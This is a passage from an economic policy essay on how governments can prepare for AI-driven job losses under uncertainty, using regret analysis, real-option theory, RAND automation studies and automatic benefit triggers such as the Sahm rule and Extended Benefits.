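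Adding futures also affects the rules differently. Suppose analysts divide fast change into three futures that differ only in detail. The worst regrets stay the same, but current programmes now meet a standard of 40 in two futures out of five instead of two out of three. Counting the futures in which a package succeeds therefore gives each future a weight, even if nobody has discussed how likely the futures are.

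The choice of which packages to compare can also distort regret. Suppose someone adds tax cuts for firms that invest in AI, with a gain of 30 if change is slow, a loss of 40 if it is medium and a loss of 250 if it is fast. This package has a worst regret of 230, so nobody choosing by regret would pick it. But it improves the best possible result under slow change, which raises the basic income's regret in that future from 80 to 110. Insurance, with a worst regret of 100, now ranks above the basic income, although neither package has changed. Prepared capacity still comes first, with a worst regret of 40. An analyst can guard against this distortion by removing packages that nobody would choose and checking whether the ranking changes.

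People may also disagree about the losses themselves. Someone who values a basic income because it reduces poverty even when jobs are plentiful might put its losses at 25 for slow change and 30 for medium change, instead of 80 and 40. The basic income's worst regret would then be 25, lower than prepared capacity's. More evidence about AI would not settle this disagreement, which is about what the payments are worth.

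### Probabilities without an agreed forecast

Some people would object that governments can use probabilities. Forecasters do estimate AI's effects, and an official who refuses to use probabilities still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for fast change. Choosing policies by their worst regret can also lead to strange choices, because a future counts the same whether its probability is one in three or one in a million.

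The table offers a way to use probabilities without agreeing on exact ones. Insurance is 5 points better than prepared capacity if change is slow or medium, and 70 points worse if it is fast. If p is the probability of fast change, insurance has the lower expected loss only when

$$5(1-p) > 70p$$

which means that p must be below 1 in 15, or about 7 percent. The basic income beats prepared capacity only if fast change is much more likely. It is 30 points better when change is fast, 25 points worse when it is medium and 70 points worse when it is slow. Even if slow change were impossible, p would have to be above 5 in 11, or about 45 percent, and it would have to be higher still if slow change were possible.

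Prepared capacity therefore has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of fast change is between about 7 and 45 percent, regardless of how the rest is split between slow and medium. One official who puts it at 10 percent and another who puts it at 40 percent can support the same package. But the range depends on the expansion working well. If prepared capacity lost 100 points instead of 50 in the fast future, insurance would be the better choice at any probability below 20 percent.

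RAND used a similar approach in 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew federal terrorism insurance. Under that programme, the government covered part of insurers' losses from very large attacks, and insurers offered terrorism cover in return. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most for whether the programme saved taxpayers money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. Members of Congress did not have to agree on either number to see that the programme would be a bad deal in only a small part of the range of plausible combinations.

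The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. They had no way to represent uncertainty about what a future Congress would do, so they assumed it would pay uninsured owners nothing. Almost any other assumption about compensation would have led them to the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the programme.

An analysis of AI policy could easily make the same mistake. If millions of people lost their jobs within a year, a government with no plan would probably improvise some kind of payment, which might arrive late and go to the wrong people. Comparing each package with a government that does nothing would exaggerate the hardship under current programmes and leave out the cost of the improvised help. In the table, halving the loss from current programmes under fast change, from 200 to 100, would reduce their worst regret from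 180 to 80, which is still well above the 30 for prepared capacity.

### RAND's test of 81 automation policies

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study published in May, applies robust decision making to AI and the economy using a real model rather than invented numbers. It examines how a government can keep the economy growing and limit inequality when competition, particularly between the United States and China, may bring AI into use before policy is ready.

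The model separates two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation gives machines tasks that people do now, as when an insurer uses AI instead of clerks to write letters about claims. Vertical automation improves work that machines already do, as when the insurer's fraud-detection software becomes more accurate. Governments in the model can encourage or discourage automation to different degrees, and Sytsma combined these incentives and disincentives into 81 policy packages.

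Sytsma then simulated the packages across thousands of futures that differed in how quickly automation spreads, how much productivity improves, and how strongly tasks complement each other. When tasks are strong complements, a slow one holds back the rest. For example, an insurer gains little from writing letters in seconds if a person still has to spend an hour checking each claim. Sytsma judged each package by the annual growth of income and of inequality, by its regret, and by its robustness, meaning here the probability of reaching a chosen goal across the futures.

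Every one of the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whether the goal was growth or lower inequality. Several kinds of package could produce moderate growth, but fewer worked as the growth target rose. Growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy required particular technological conditions as well as particular policies, even if the government accepted a faster rise in inequality.

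Whether to also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself. Sytsma recommends strongly encouraging vertical automation and moderately restraining horizontal automation, particularly for governments that want to keep growth at its historical rate while managing inequality. They could do this through existing institutions, such as labour organisations, professional standards and the tax system.

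RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Impacts* (2025) quotes Sytsma's claim that policymakers can make informed choices about these incentives without knowing exactly how AI will develop. The study supports this claim well for vertical automation, which is part of the best policy packages whatever the goal. The support is weaker for horizontal automation, the kind that puts people out of work, because the right policy depends on how quickly automation spreads, which governments do not know.

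Historical evidence fits the emphasis on improving machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds, in preliminary estimates for key US sectors, that most past productivity growth came from better machines and other capital. The productivity of capital grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general efficiency combined. But the paper also finds that the main benefit of automation was moving work to machines that improve quickly. Restraining horizontal automation now would therefore leave fewer tasks to benefit from later improvements in machines, which could make the policy's economic losses over several decades larger than they first appear.

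Governments would also struggle to tell vertical automation from horizontal automation. When an insurer installs a better language model, its existing chatbot gives better answers, which is vertical automation, but the model may also write letters that clerks used to write, which is horizontal. A tax official could not easily decide whether to reward such a purchase. Sytsma recognises the problem and recommends research into measuring the two separately in firms or industries.

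*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), by the same economist, uses probabilities instead. It compares an economy where AI is only ever a tool for people with one where AI agents can replace workers and researchers. Its Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values for the uncertain factors from assumed probability distributions and runs the model with each set. In the simulations, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average from 2025 to 2045. The median difference was 2.6 points, lower than the average because some runs with extremely fast growth raised the average. In about 2 percent of runs, the economy without agents grew faster.

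The probability of those extreme runs is also the hardest to estimate. Sytsma calculates that giving up AI agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. The exact figure depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk, so even a fully probabilistic analysis does not produce a single answer.

Neither study tests policies that would help people who lose their jobs. The 81 packages change how firms automate but do not include unemployment insurance, retraining, a basic income or public services. A package could therefore do well on growth and inequality over many years even if a dismissed bookkeeper went two years without an income. The Monte Carlo study leaves out the costs of the transition and the distribution of the gains. Its upper scenario also assumes that people have solved how to make autonomous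 AI safe.

D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues (2025) modelled some of the missing policies in *Exploring policy responses to labour-saving technologies*, comparing a basic income, a job guarantee (a public promise of work to anyone who wants it) and shorter working hours. In their model, the job guarantee reduced unemployment but increased the government's deficit. Shorter hours increased workers' share of income and reduced both the deficit and inequality. A finance minister and an employment minister could choose different policies based on these results, which is why robust decision making has people agree on their measures of success before anyone runs a model.

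Testing a whole portfolio would mean simulating policies like these across thousands of futures, as Sytsma did with automation incentives. The model would also have to include each policy's lead time. Otherwise a basic income that needs three years to set up would look just as useful in a fast future as one that could begin next month.

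## When to act now, when to wait and when to prepare

A measure's lead time affects both how useful it is and when a government has to decide on it. Economists' theory of when to make decisions that are hard to undo centres on the real option, which is the right, but not the duty, to take or expand an action later. A town that buys the field next to its school has a real option. It can build classrooms there if more children arrive, and if they don't, it loses at most the price of the field.

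### The value of waiting

Part of the theory of when to wait comes from nature conservation. McDonald and Siegel open an early paper on the value of waiting to invest with a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The usual test, whether the benefits exceed the costs, does not account for what the government might learn by waiting. If it waits, it can still dig next year, but if it digs and then learns that the wetland was worth more than it thought, it cannot restore the wetland. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should therefore give preservation some extra value, even if they do not mind taking risks.

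Twenty years later, Dixit and Pindyck's book on investment under uncertainty applied similar reasoning to business. *Lectures on Real Options* (Pindyck, 2008) gives an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now gives an expected profit of $300. An owner who waits a year builds only if the price rises, and then earns $850. Because the chance of that is one half and the profit comes a year later, waiting is worth $386 today, which is $86 more than building now.

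The $86 gain from waiting is the value of learning the price minus the loss from delay. An owner who waited a year and then built regardless of the price would make $273 in today's money, $27 less than by building now. Knowing the price before deciding raises the $273 to $386, so the information is worth $113. Environmental economists usually measure the $113 and investment theorists the $86. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) and *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) examine how the two measures relate. Delaying a policy is likewise worthwhile only when the information gained is worth more than the loss from delay.

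The gain from waiting can be large. In McDonald and Siegel's simulations, it may be best to wait until an investment's benefits are twice its cost. But according to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, there is a gain from waiting only if the future is uncertain, the action is hard to reverse, and a later decision-maker will know more.

### How lead time reverses the argument

Pindyck's factory takes only a week to build. If it took a year, building now would be worth $200 and waiting $318, so the owner should still wait. The longer construction time doesn't change the answer because the owner loses only some sales by waiting.

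If a government waits for evidence of fast change before helping displaced workers, much of that evidence will be people losing their jobs. The harm will have begun by the time the government decides to act, and people will go without help while the government arranges it.

Suppose a measure costs 10 points to build. If fast change arrives before the measure is ready, the delay causes a further loss of 90. Let p be the probability of fast change. Building now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if change is slow and 100 if it is fast, since the government then has to build the measure anyway, so the expected cost is 100p. Building now is better whenever p is above 10 percent. In general, if building costs C and the delay costs D, the government should build now when

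$$p > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

If the delay costs only 10, the threshold is 50 percent. A government that sees a one-in-four chance of fast change should build the measure that would cost more to delay and put off the other, even though both cost the same to build.

The size of the delay loss depends on the lead time and on how much warning the government gets. If each month without help adds 3 points to the loss, a lead time of 30 months produces a loss of 90, and a lead time of just over three months produces a loss of 10. With a year's warning, the 30-month measure would arrive only 18 months late, so the loss would fall to 54 and the threshold would rise to about 16 percent. If the warning were as long as the lead time, waiting would always be the better choice.

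Governments may get little warning of disruption to the labour market, partly because firms can also benefit from waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install AI now, run a pilot or wait. If an installed system captures only a small share of later improvements, expecting faster progress gives the firm more reason to wait. Tewari, an investor, calls this the AI waiting paradox. A labour market that shows little change could therefore mean that many firms are waiting for better models, and they might then all install them within a short period.

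### Paying for preparation

Instead of building now or waiting, the government in the example can prepare. It can pay 2 points today for designs, a small staff and a pilot, and the other 8 only if fast change comes. Because much of the slow work would already be done, the loss from delay would fall from 90 to 20. The expected cost is 2 + 28p.

| Probability of fast change | Build now | Wait | Prepare |
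|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 10 | 40 | 13.2 |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss when the probability of fast change is between about 3 and 29 percent, so officials could agree on it even if their estimates differed by a factor of five. If they instead chose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, they would build now, because building now is never more than 10 points worse than the best choice, while preparing is 20 points worse if change is fast.

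The result depends on preparation being cheap. Designs go out of date and staff leave, so a government that wants to keep the option for several years has to keep paying for it. If the total cost were 6 points instead of 2, preparing would be best only between about 8 and 14 percent. If it were more than 7.2 points, preparing would never be best.

The case for preparing also depends on whether the preparation shortens the later delay, which a pilot does not always do. In Tewari's model, a pilot beats waiting only when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, however uncertain the future is. Advice to start small should therefore add that the small version must teach something that carries over to the large one. For example, giving 1,000 people in one city a monthly payment can show how they spend it and whether they work less. But it does little to help a government pay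 200 million people, because the hard part is knowing who and where they are. A trial run of the national payment system would shorten the delay more, even if it paid everyone only one dollar.

### Which action is hard to undo?

Option theory gives a reason to be cautious about irreversible actions. Most people in the AI policy debate accept this, but they disagree about which action it applies to.

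*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, treats passing a law as the step that is hard to reverse. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option", because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. The immediate net benefits of a new rule should therefore be large enough to outweigh the flexibility regulators lose by adopting it. Rinehart adds that AI is still regulated while they wait, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already apply to it, along with consumer protection law and the courts. An article in the National Law Review says laws are hard to reverse because special interests defend them, as do legislators who want to protect their reputations.

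This argument is about regulating AI and applies only partly to helping workers. It is strong for permanent payments, because people who receive a benefit will defend it as firmly as any lobby. It is weaker for temporary help. A law that lengthens unemployment benefits for 18 months expires without a vote, so passing it gives up little flexibility.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but they think governments have to spend money to keep their options open. They start from four assumptions:

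- AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- Its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

Their proposals include requiring AI developers to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts, possibly with a reserve corps that could advise in an emergency. They would also let agencies update legal definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A law that listed the occupations eligible for help with AI job losses could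 become outdated just as quickly.

Rinehart disagrees with Winter and Bullock mainly over whether governments already have the options they want to keep. Another essay, AEI's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, recommends that governments wait and "maintain regulatory options". Winter and Bullock would answer that an agency without expert staff or good information has few options to maintain. The evidence on job losses favours their view. Unemployment insurance already gives governments one way to respond, but it does little for graduates who have never had a job, and its offices can process only a limited number of claims at once.

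Winter and Bullock go much further, arguing that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparation. They think the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth its cost. The example above supports a limited version of this. At a 5 percent probability of fast change, preparation prevents an expected loss of 3.6 points, so it is worth paying 2 points for it but not 4. Unlimited spending makes sense only if the possible loss is also close to unlimited. They argue that the possible loss from AI as a whole is that large, which may justify spending a few million dollars on economists and programmers. It doesn't justify a payment to every adult, because each year of unnecessary payments takes money from schools and hospitals.

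They also discuss the objection that a government with new tools will look for reasons to use them. They answer that most of their measures gather information or build skills, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the risk of misuse. An office that prepares emergency payments would be harder to keep neutral, since politicians would be tempted to use it before elections.

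### Starting small while the effects are unclear

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through four scenarios for AI's effect on the US economy, then compares three approaches to supporting workers. The federal government could wait until the effects are clearer, start small programmes now, or pass laws now that take effect only if conditions worsen.

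Waiting would let policymakers target the problems that actually appear. But data take time to collect and analyse, and politicians then take more time to agree. During the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports from around 2000, much of the policy discussion began only after the economic and social damage had become entrenched.

Dynan and colleagues add a less obvious risk of waiting. In their most extreme scenario, the gains from AI go to people who own capital. If the government waited until that was certain, the owners might have become powerful enough to block some policies altogether, so waiting can itself be irreversible. The National Law Review warns of the same mechanism, in which interest groups keep whatever suits them in place, but here it is an argument for acting early. Which risk matters more depends on the policy. People who receive new benefits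 start defending them within a few years, whereas the opponents of a capital tax increase grow richer each year it is postponed.

Two examples of small programmes are a modernised form of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave training and income support to workers who lost jobs to imports, and a public fund that buys a modest amount of shares. The government could expand either programme faster than it could create one from scratch. Both might be useful even without AI, because people will keep losing jobs to trade and older technologies, and shares have a higher expected return than the debt that would pay for them, although they carry more risk.

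That side benefit can change which choice is best. If a measure in the earlier example were worth 6 of its 10 points even when AI changes little, its net cost would be 4 points, and building it now would beat waiting at any probability above 4 percent. Preparing would be the best choice only between about 3 and 7 percent.

Dynan and colleagues think the costs of acting early "might not be large", but they leave others to estimate them. This is the main gap in their argument, because the threshold for acting early depends on these costs. A limited programme for displaced workers is probably cheap enough to justify acting early. For the share purchases, that depends on whether the fund stays small and politicians keep out of its investment decisions.

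In practice, the United States is waiting, though it has not decided to. Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the news service The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

### What flexibility costs

Waiting helps only if new information arrives, and sometimes that happens only when somebody acts. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a case in which AI brings a benefit and may also cause a larger harm. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely the regulator is to discover the harm if it exists.

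A trial of AI can be worthwhile even when its first year is expected to bring a loss, because it gives the regulator information that waiting would not. In an invented example, AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, with some chance that it also does damage of 4 a year. Using it for a single year is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is below 25 percent. But if a full year of use always reveals any damage, and the regulator can then stop, the second year brings either a benefit of 1 or nothing. Ignoring interest, a trial is then worthwhile up to a 40 percent chance of damage.

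The conclusion changes if adoption is irreversible. An optimistic regulator should then go more slowly than if learning were impossible, while a pessimistic one may still want to allow a little use to learn from it. The conclusion also changes if researchers can find the harms without wide use, which Gans calls "lab learning". *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes this assumption. In its model, society learns about the risks as time passes, and the best path is gradual adoption.

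Job losses fit neither case neatly. Laboratory tests can show whether AI can do a bookkeeper's tasks but not how many bookkeepers firms will dismiss, so some of the learning has to come from use. Firms can switch off an AI system, but by then the people they dismissed have often moved away or lost their skills. This supports letting adoption proceed while monitoring it closely and preparing help for the people it harms. Gans treats social security as this kind of insurance. When learning comes from use and adoption is reversible, such insurance also reduces the need to learn quickly, because each mistake does less damage.

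The same applies to policies. A government that waits to see whether wage insurance works will learn nothing unless some government tries it.

Flexibility also makes it harder for people to plan around the government. Rinehart concedes that a regulator's option to wait creates regulatory uncertainty for companies. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) calculates what this can cost in an example where a government wants a firm to make an investment of 6. The firm earns 1 in each period after investing, so it earns 2 if it invests now and 1 if it waits, plus any subsidy. The government will learn later whether each unit of subsidy costs it 1 or 2, which are equally likely.

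The cheapest plan is to promise a subsidy of 8 if money turns out to be cheap and nothing if it is expensive. The firm's expected subsidy is 4, just enough to cover its loss, and the government's expected cost is also 4. But if the government cannot reserve the subsidy for firms that invest early, the firm will wait and invest only if the subsidy is 8. To stop it waiting, the government has to promise 5 if money is cheap and 3 if it is expensive. The average subsidy is still 4, but the government's expected cost rises to 5.5 because it now pays part of the subsidy when money is expensive.

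Training for displaced workers could suffer in the same way. If the government might withdraw funding after a year, a college will hesitate to hire teachers for a new course, and a worker will hesitate to leave a shrinking occupation for a two-year course. A government that keeps every decision open could therefore have no courses to expand when it needs them. It could instead guarantee funding for a small number of places for five years and make only the extra places conditional.

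### When the later step never comes

Unlike the holder of a financial option, a government that prepares a measure has no enforceable contract with the politicians who will be in office when the measure is needed. Tewari draws on Adner and Levinthal (2004), who warn that a series of decisions is not automatically a real option. The holder needs a credible right to take the later step, a limit on what it can lose, and a real choice when the time comes.

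In AI policy, the weakest part of the case for preparing is the assumption that the government will be able to take the later step. In the earlier example, when fast change has a 20 percent chance, preparing has an expected cost of 7.6 points, against 10 for building now. That assumes the government is certain to fund the second stage. If the chance of funding is only 50 percent, and the country otherwise ends up as badly off as if it had waited, the expected cost of preparing rises to 14.8 points. With the same 20 percent chance of fast change, preparing is better than building now only if the second stage has at least an 83 percent chance of being funded.

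Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, as Winter and Bullock point out. But it agreed on very large emergency payments within weeks of the pandemic reaching the United States in 2020. A sudden rise in joblessness might produce the same urgency. A slow loss of entry-level jobs probably would not, so a plan that relies on a later vote is least reliable when the damage builds up gradually. One remedy is to pass the law for the later step in advance.

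A limit on losses can also fail. If a temporary programme gains enough supporters to survive without doing any good, it becomes a permanent cost to the government. The later choice between expanding and ending the programme is not a real one unless someone says beforehand which results would lead to each.

### Sorting measures by lead time and reversibility

Reversibility is a matter of degree. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, distinguishes effects that fade on their own from those that someone has to undo. It also notes that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually, and sometimes removes the chance to act. The table applies both ideas to some common measures. The entries are rough judgements for a country like the United States, which has no single register of its residents.

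| Measure | Time to first effect | How hard it is to undo | Sensible step before the speed is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Weeks, if claims offices can cope | Easy with an end date | Wait, but repair the claims offices |
| Wage insurance | A year or more for a new scheme | Fairly easy: each person's payments end | Run it on a small scale |
| New retraining courses | One to three years, including the course | Easy | Fund a few places for several years |
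| System that can pay every household | Years | Easy: the state can close it | Build now |
| Permanent payment to every adult | Weeks with such a system, years without | Very hard | Draft the law but do not start payments |
| Public investment fund | Many years before it pays out much | Easy to sell, but later shares may cost more | Buy modestly |

Governments can often separate the slow part of a measure from the part that is hard to undo. With a payment to every adult, the slow part is finding people and setting up a way to pay them, which a government could later abandon with little loss. The part that is hard to undo is the promise of an income for life, which a legislature can make quickly. Doing the slow work first removes most of the lead time and lets the government delay the promise.

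Much of an investment fund's value comes from starting early. If AI raises share prices quickly, a government that waits for proof will pay the higher prices, even if it has prepared the fund in advance.

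## Rules that start help automatically

Lawmakers may prepare a measure but never vote to use it. A trigger removes the need for that vote. It is a rule, set in advance, that starts, enlarges or ends a measure when an indicator crosses a chosen value. But lawmakers then have to decide years ahead which number to treat as a sign that people need help.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has five parts: an indicator, a threshold, a persistence test, a response and an end rule. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills 2025) specifies all five. The plan would tax company shares to pay for cash payments and replace lost government revenue, but only if job loss became worse than at any time since the Great Depression.

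The indicator is the number that the rule watches. Mills combines unemployment, underemployment (having less work than one wants) and falling real wages:

$$J = (100 - E) + (U_6 - U_3) + 2(P - W)\frac{E}{100}$$

E is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. U₃ is the headline unemployment rate, and U₆ is a broader rate that also counts people who recently stopped looking for work and part-time workers who want full-time jobs. P is price inflation and W is wage growth. In normal times J is about 22. Mills estimates that it would have peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis and at nearly 30 in the pandemic.

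J would reach the threshold of 37 if, for example, the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work fell from 80 to 70 percent, the gap between the two unemployment rates grew from 3 to 6 points, and prices rose one point faster than wages.

The persistence test requires J to stay above 37 for six months in a row before the tax starts, so ordinary recessions and brief shocks don't trigger it. Each quarter, companies would then owe 0.01 percent of their shares for every point by which J exceeds 22, up to 0.49 percent. The tax ends when J falls to 33. The gap between 37 and 33 keeps it from starting and stopping every few months.

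These choices have drawbacks. If jobs disappeared quickly and for good, the six-month test would delay help by half a year. The formula can also react to things other than AI. American hourly wages rose by 3 percent and prices by 3.7 percent in the year to November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Those figures would put the wage part of J almost 3 points higher than in normal times, even if no one had lost a job. If AI made goods much cheaper, J would fall, even if many people were out of work.

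### Why Extended Benefits start late

The United States has had an automatic trigger for extending unemployment insurance since 1970. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high enough. No state has paid extended benefits for any week since April 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026).

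Every state uses the insured unemployment rate to decide when extra weeks of unemployment benefits start. This rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. Over 13 weeks, it must average at least 5 percent and be at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the two previous years. States can also adopt a test based on the total unemployment rate, which comes from a household survey. That rate must be at least 6.5 percent and at least 110 percent of its level in either of the two previous years. If it reaches 8 percent, the extra benefits last 20 weeks instead of 13.

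The programme starts late partly because these thresholds are high. In the recession that began in December 2007, the national unemployment rate did not pass 6.5 percent until October 2008. It also starts late because states normally pay half the cost, so many avoid the easier test. Only 12 states had that test before 2009, according to *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (Congdon and Vroman, 2021). When the federal government temporarily took over the full cost, 26 more states and the District of Columbia adopted it. Those adoptions led to more than two-thirds of all first payments between 2008 and 2012.

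The comparison with earlier years, called the look-back, can disqualify a state in a long slump while unemployment is still high. If the rate rises to 9 percent and stays there, it is eventually no higher than it was two years earlier, and the state fails the test. In 2010 Congress responded by letting states look back three years instead of two, but the change expired in 2013.

Another defect of the insured rate is that, since 1980, it has excluded people on extended benefits. When the long-term unemployed use up their 26 weeks, the rate falls as if they had found work. In Minnesota in December 2020, the official rate fell to 4.8 percent, just below the threshold, and extended benefits ended, as Bell, Hedin and colleagues describe in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*. Including people on extensions, the rate was 7.41 percent and rising. All 25,302 recipients lost their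 extended benefits at once because the programme's end rule stops every payment at the same time. By April 2021, the same flaw had ended extended benefits in 33 states and territories.

An indicator based on claims also misses most self-employed people and graduates who have never had a job, because they can't claim. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that tests based on total unemployment reach substantially more of the people who run out of regular benefits.

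### The Sahm rule on a fast path and a slow one

A rule can start help sooner if it is triggered by a rise in unemployment rather than a high level of it. The best-known example is in Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, a 2019 proposal to send cash to everyone early in a recession. According to the Hamilton Project, the policy group that published it, payments would start when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low in the previous 12 months. The payments would total about 0.7 percent of GDP.

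Suppose unemployment starts at 4 percent, the American rate in November 2026, and rises by 0.3 points a month. After three months it is 0.9 points higher and its three-month average is up 0.6 points, which triggers the Sahm rule.

If unemployment instead rises by only 0.03 points a month, it is 1.8 points higher after five years. In a labour force of today's size, that is about 3.1 million more people out of work, the same number as on the fast path after six months. But the three-month average is never more than 0.36 points above its level a year earlier, so the rule is never triggered. No steady rise slower than half a point a year would trigger it.

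A level trigger, which starts help when unemployment reaches a fixed value, does respond to the slow rise. The table compares the Sahm rule with two level triggers and the optional test for Extended Benefits, assuming every state has the national unemployment rate. On the fast path, unemployment reaches 7 percent after ten months and stays there, as it might if jobs became permanently scarcer.

| Trigger | Fast path: up 0.3 points a month to 7%, then flat | Slow path: up 0.03 points a month |
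|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Fires in month 3, lapses in month 22 | Never fires |
| 1 point above the start | Fires in month 4, stays on | Fires in month 34 |
| 2 points above the start | Fires in month 7, stays on | Fires in month 67 |
| Extended Benefits, optional test | Fires in month 10, lapses in month 33 | Fires in month 85 |

The Sahm rule triggers first on the fast path, but its condition lapses in month 22 because unemployment has been high for so long that even the lowest rate of the past 12 months is close to 7 percent. Extended Benefits lapse in month 33 for the same reason. Under either test, help eventually ends even if unemployment stays high, just as it would in a recovery. On the slow path, Extended Benefits would also end once unemployment passed about 7.9 percent, because a rise of 0.72 points in two years would then be an increase of less than 10 percent.

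To cover both fast and slow AI progress, help should start when the Sahm rule is triggered or when unemployment reaches a set level, whichever comes first, and end only when unemployment falls back near its starting point. Sahm's own proposal partly does this. After the first payment, people would get another each year only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 percentage points in total.

The level trigger needs a fixed baseline, such as average unemployment in the two years before the law passes, because a moving baseline would rise along with unemployment. It should also have more than one step. A 2-point rise takes more than five years on the slow path, but a 1-point trigger would fire at 5 percent, and American unemployment has been above that for most of the past 50 years. The first step should therefore provide help that is useful in an ordinary weak labour market, such as longer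 unemployment benefits. Larger payments could wait for the second step.

The Sahm rule can also give a false signal. It reached its threshold in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. Automatic payments on the scale Sahm proposed would have cost around $200 billion.

### What simulations of automatic benefits found

In practice, American workers have depended more on Congress than on Extended Benefits. Congress has passed temporary extensions of unemployment insurance in every recession of the past 40 years. *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, 2022) tests whether fixed rules would have done better.

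They used American labour market data from 1996 to 2019 to simulate a population of workers in each state, with a weekly record of who had a job, who was unemployed and who qualified for benefits. They then replayed the years 2001 to 2015, which include two recessions, under 18 sets of rules. Each combined three choices:

- A national Sahm trigger could add 26 weeks of benefits, 52 weeks or none.
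- A level trigger in each state could have one, three or four steps. The simplest added 26 weeks when unemployment passed 6.5 percent, and the most generous started with 13 weeks at 5.5 percent and rose to 52 weeks at 8.5 percent.
- When a trigger switched off, people already on extended benefits either lost them at once (a "hard landing") or kept some or all of their remaining weeks (a "soft landing").

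They chose a national Sahm trigger after comparing it with state versions. In the six months after the national trigger fired, a state's unemployment rate never fell, and in about half the cases it rose by at least another point. State triggers often gave false alarms, with unemployment then staying flat or falling, partly because early state figures are unreliable and are later revised.

Adding a Sahm trigger always meant the average week of extra benefits went to people in a stronger labour market, because the rule can start benefits when unemployment is low and only beginning to rise. A lower threshold might bring people benefits a month earlier, but it increases the risk of paying for a downturn that does not come. Dizikes (2022) quotes Gruber on this trade-off in *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*.

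Congress's extensions of unemployment benefits covered about as many weeks as the common proposals for automatic triggers would have, and more of those weeks fell when jobs were hardest to find. But workers faced uncertainty, because emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. Benefits lapsed three times in 2010 alone, once for seven weeks, and Congdon and Vroman report that many claimants then had to apply again.

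Chodorow-Reich and colleagues conclude that making extensions of unemployment benefits automatic would cost almost nothing extra, since Congress extends benefits anyway. But the Congressional Budget Office has to compare a proposal with current law, which contains no future emergency extensions, so it counts the whole cost as new spending. Gruber blames this method for the absence of automatic triggers.

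These results apply best to a sudden shock, because both recessions were visible crises in which politicians had good reason to act. On the slow path, there might never be a recession, and Congress might never pass an extension. A rule would then pay benefits that nobody would otherwise have paid, so it would do much more good than in the simulations but also cost more. The preference for a national trigger may not apply to AI either, because if AI hit a few cities with many office jobs, their unemployment could rise steeply while the national rate barely moved.

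### Which indicator to watch

American unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, but the labour force, the people who work or look for work, shrank by about 1 million, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. A labour force can shrink because people retire or fewer immigrants arrive, and an economist quoted by Rainey thinks the economy is at or near full employment. But the unemployment rate could fall in the same way if people gave up looking for work because AI had taken the jobs they could do.

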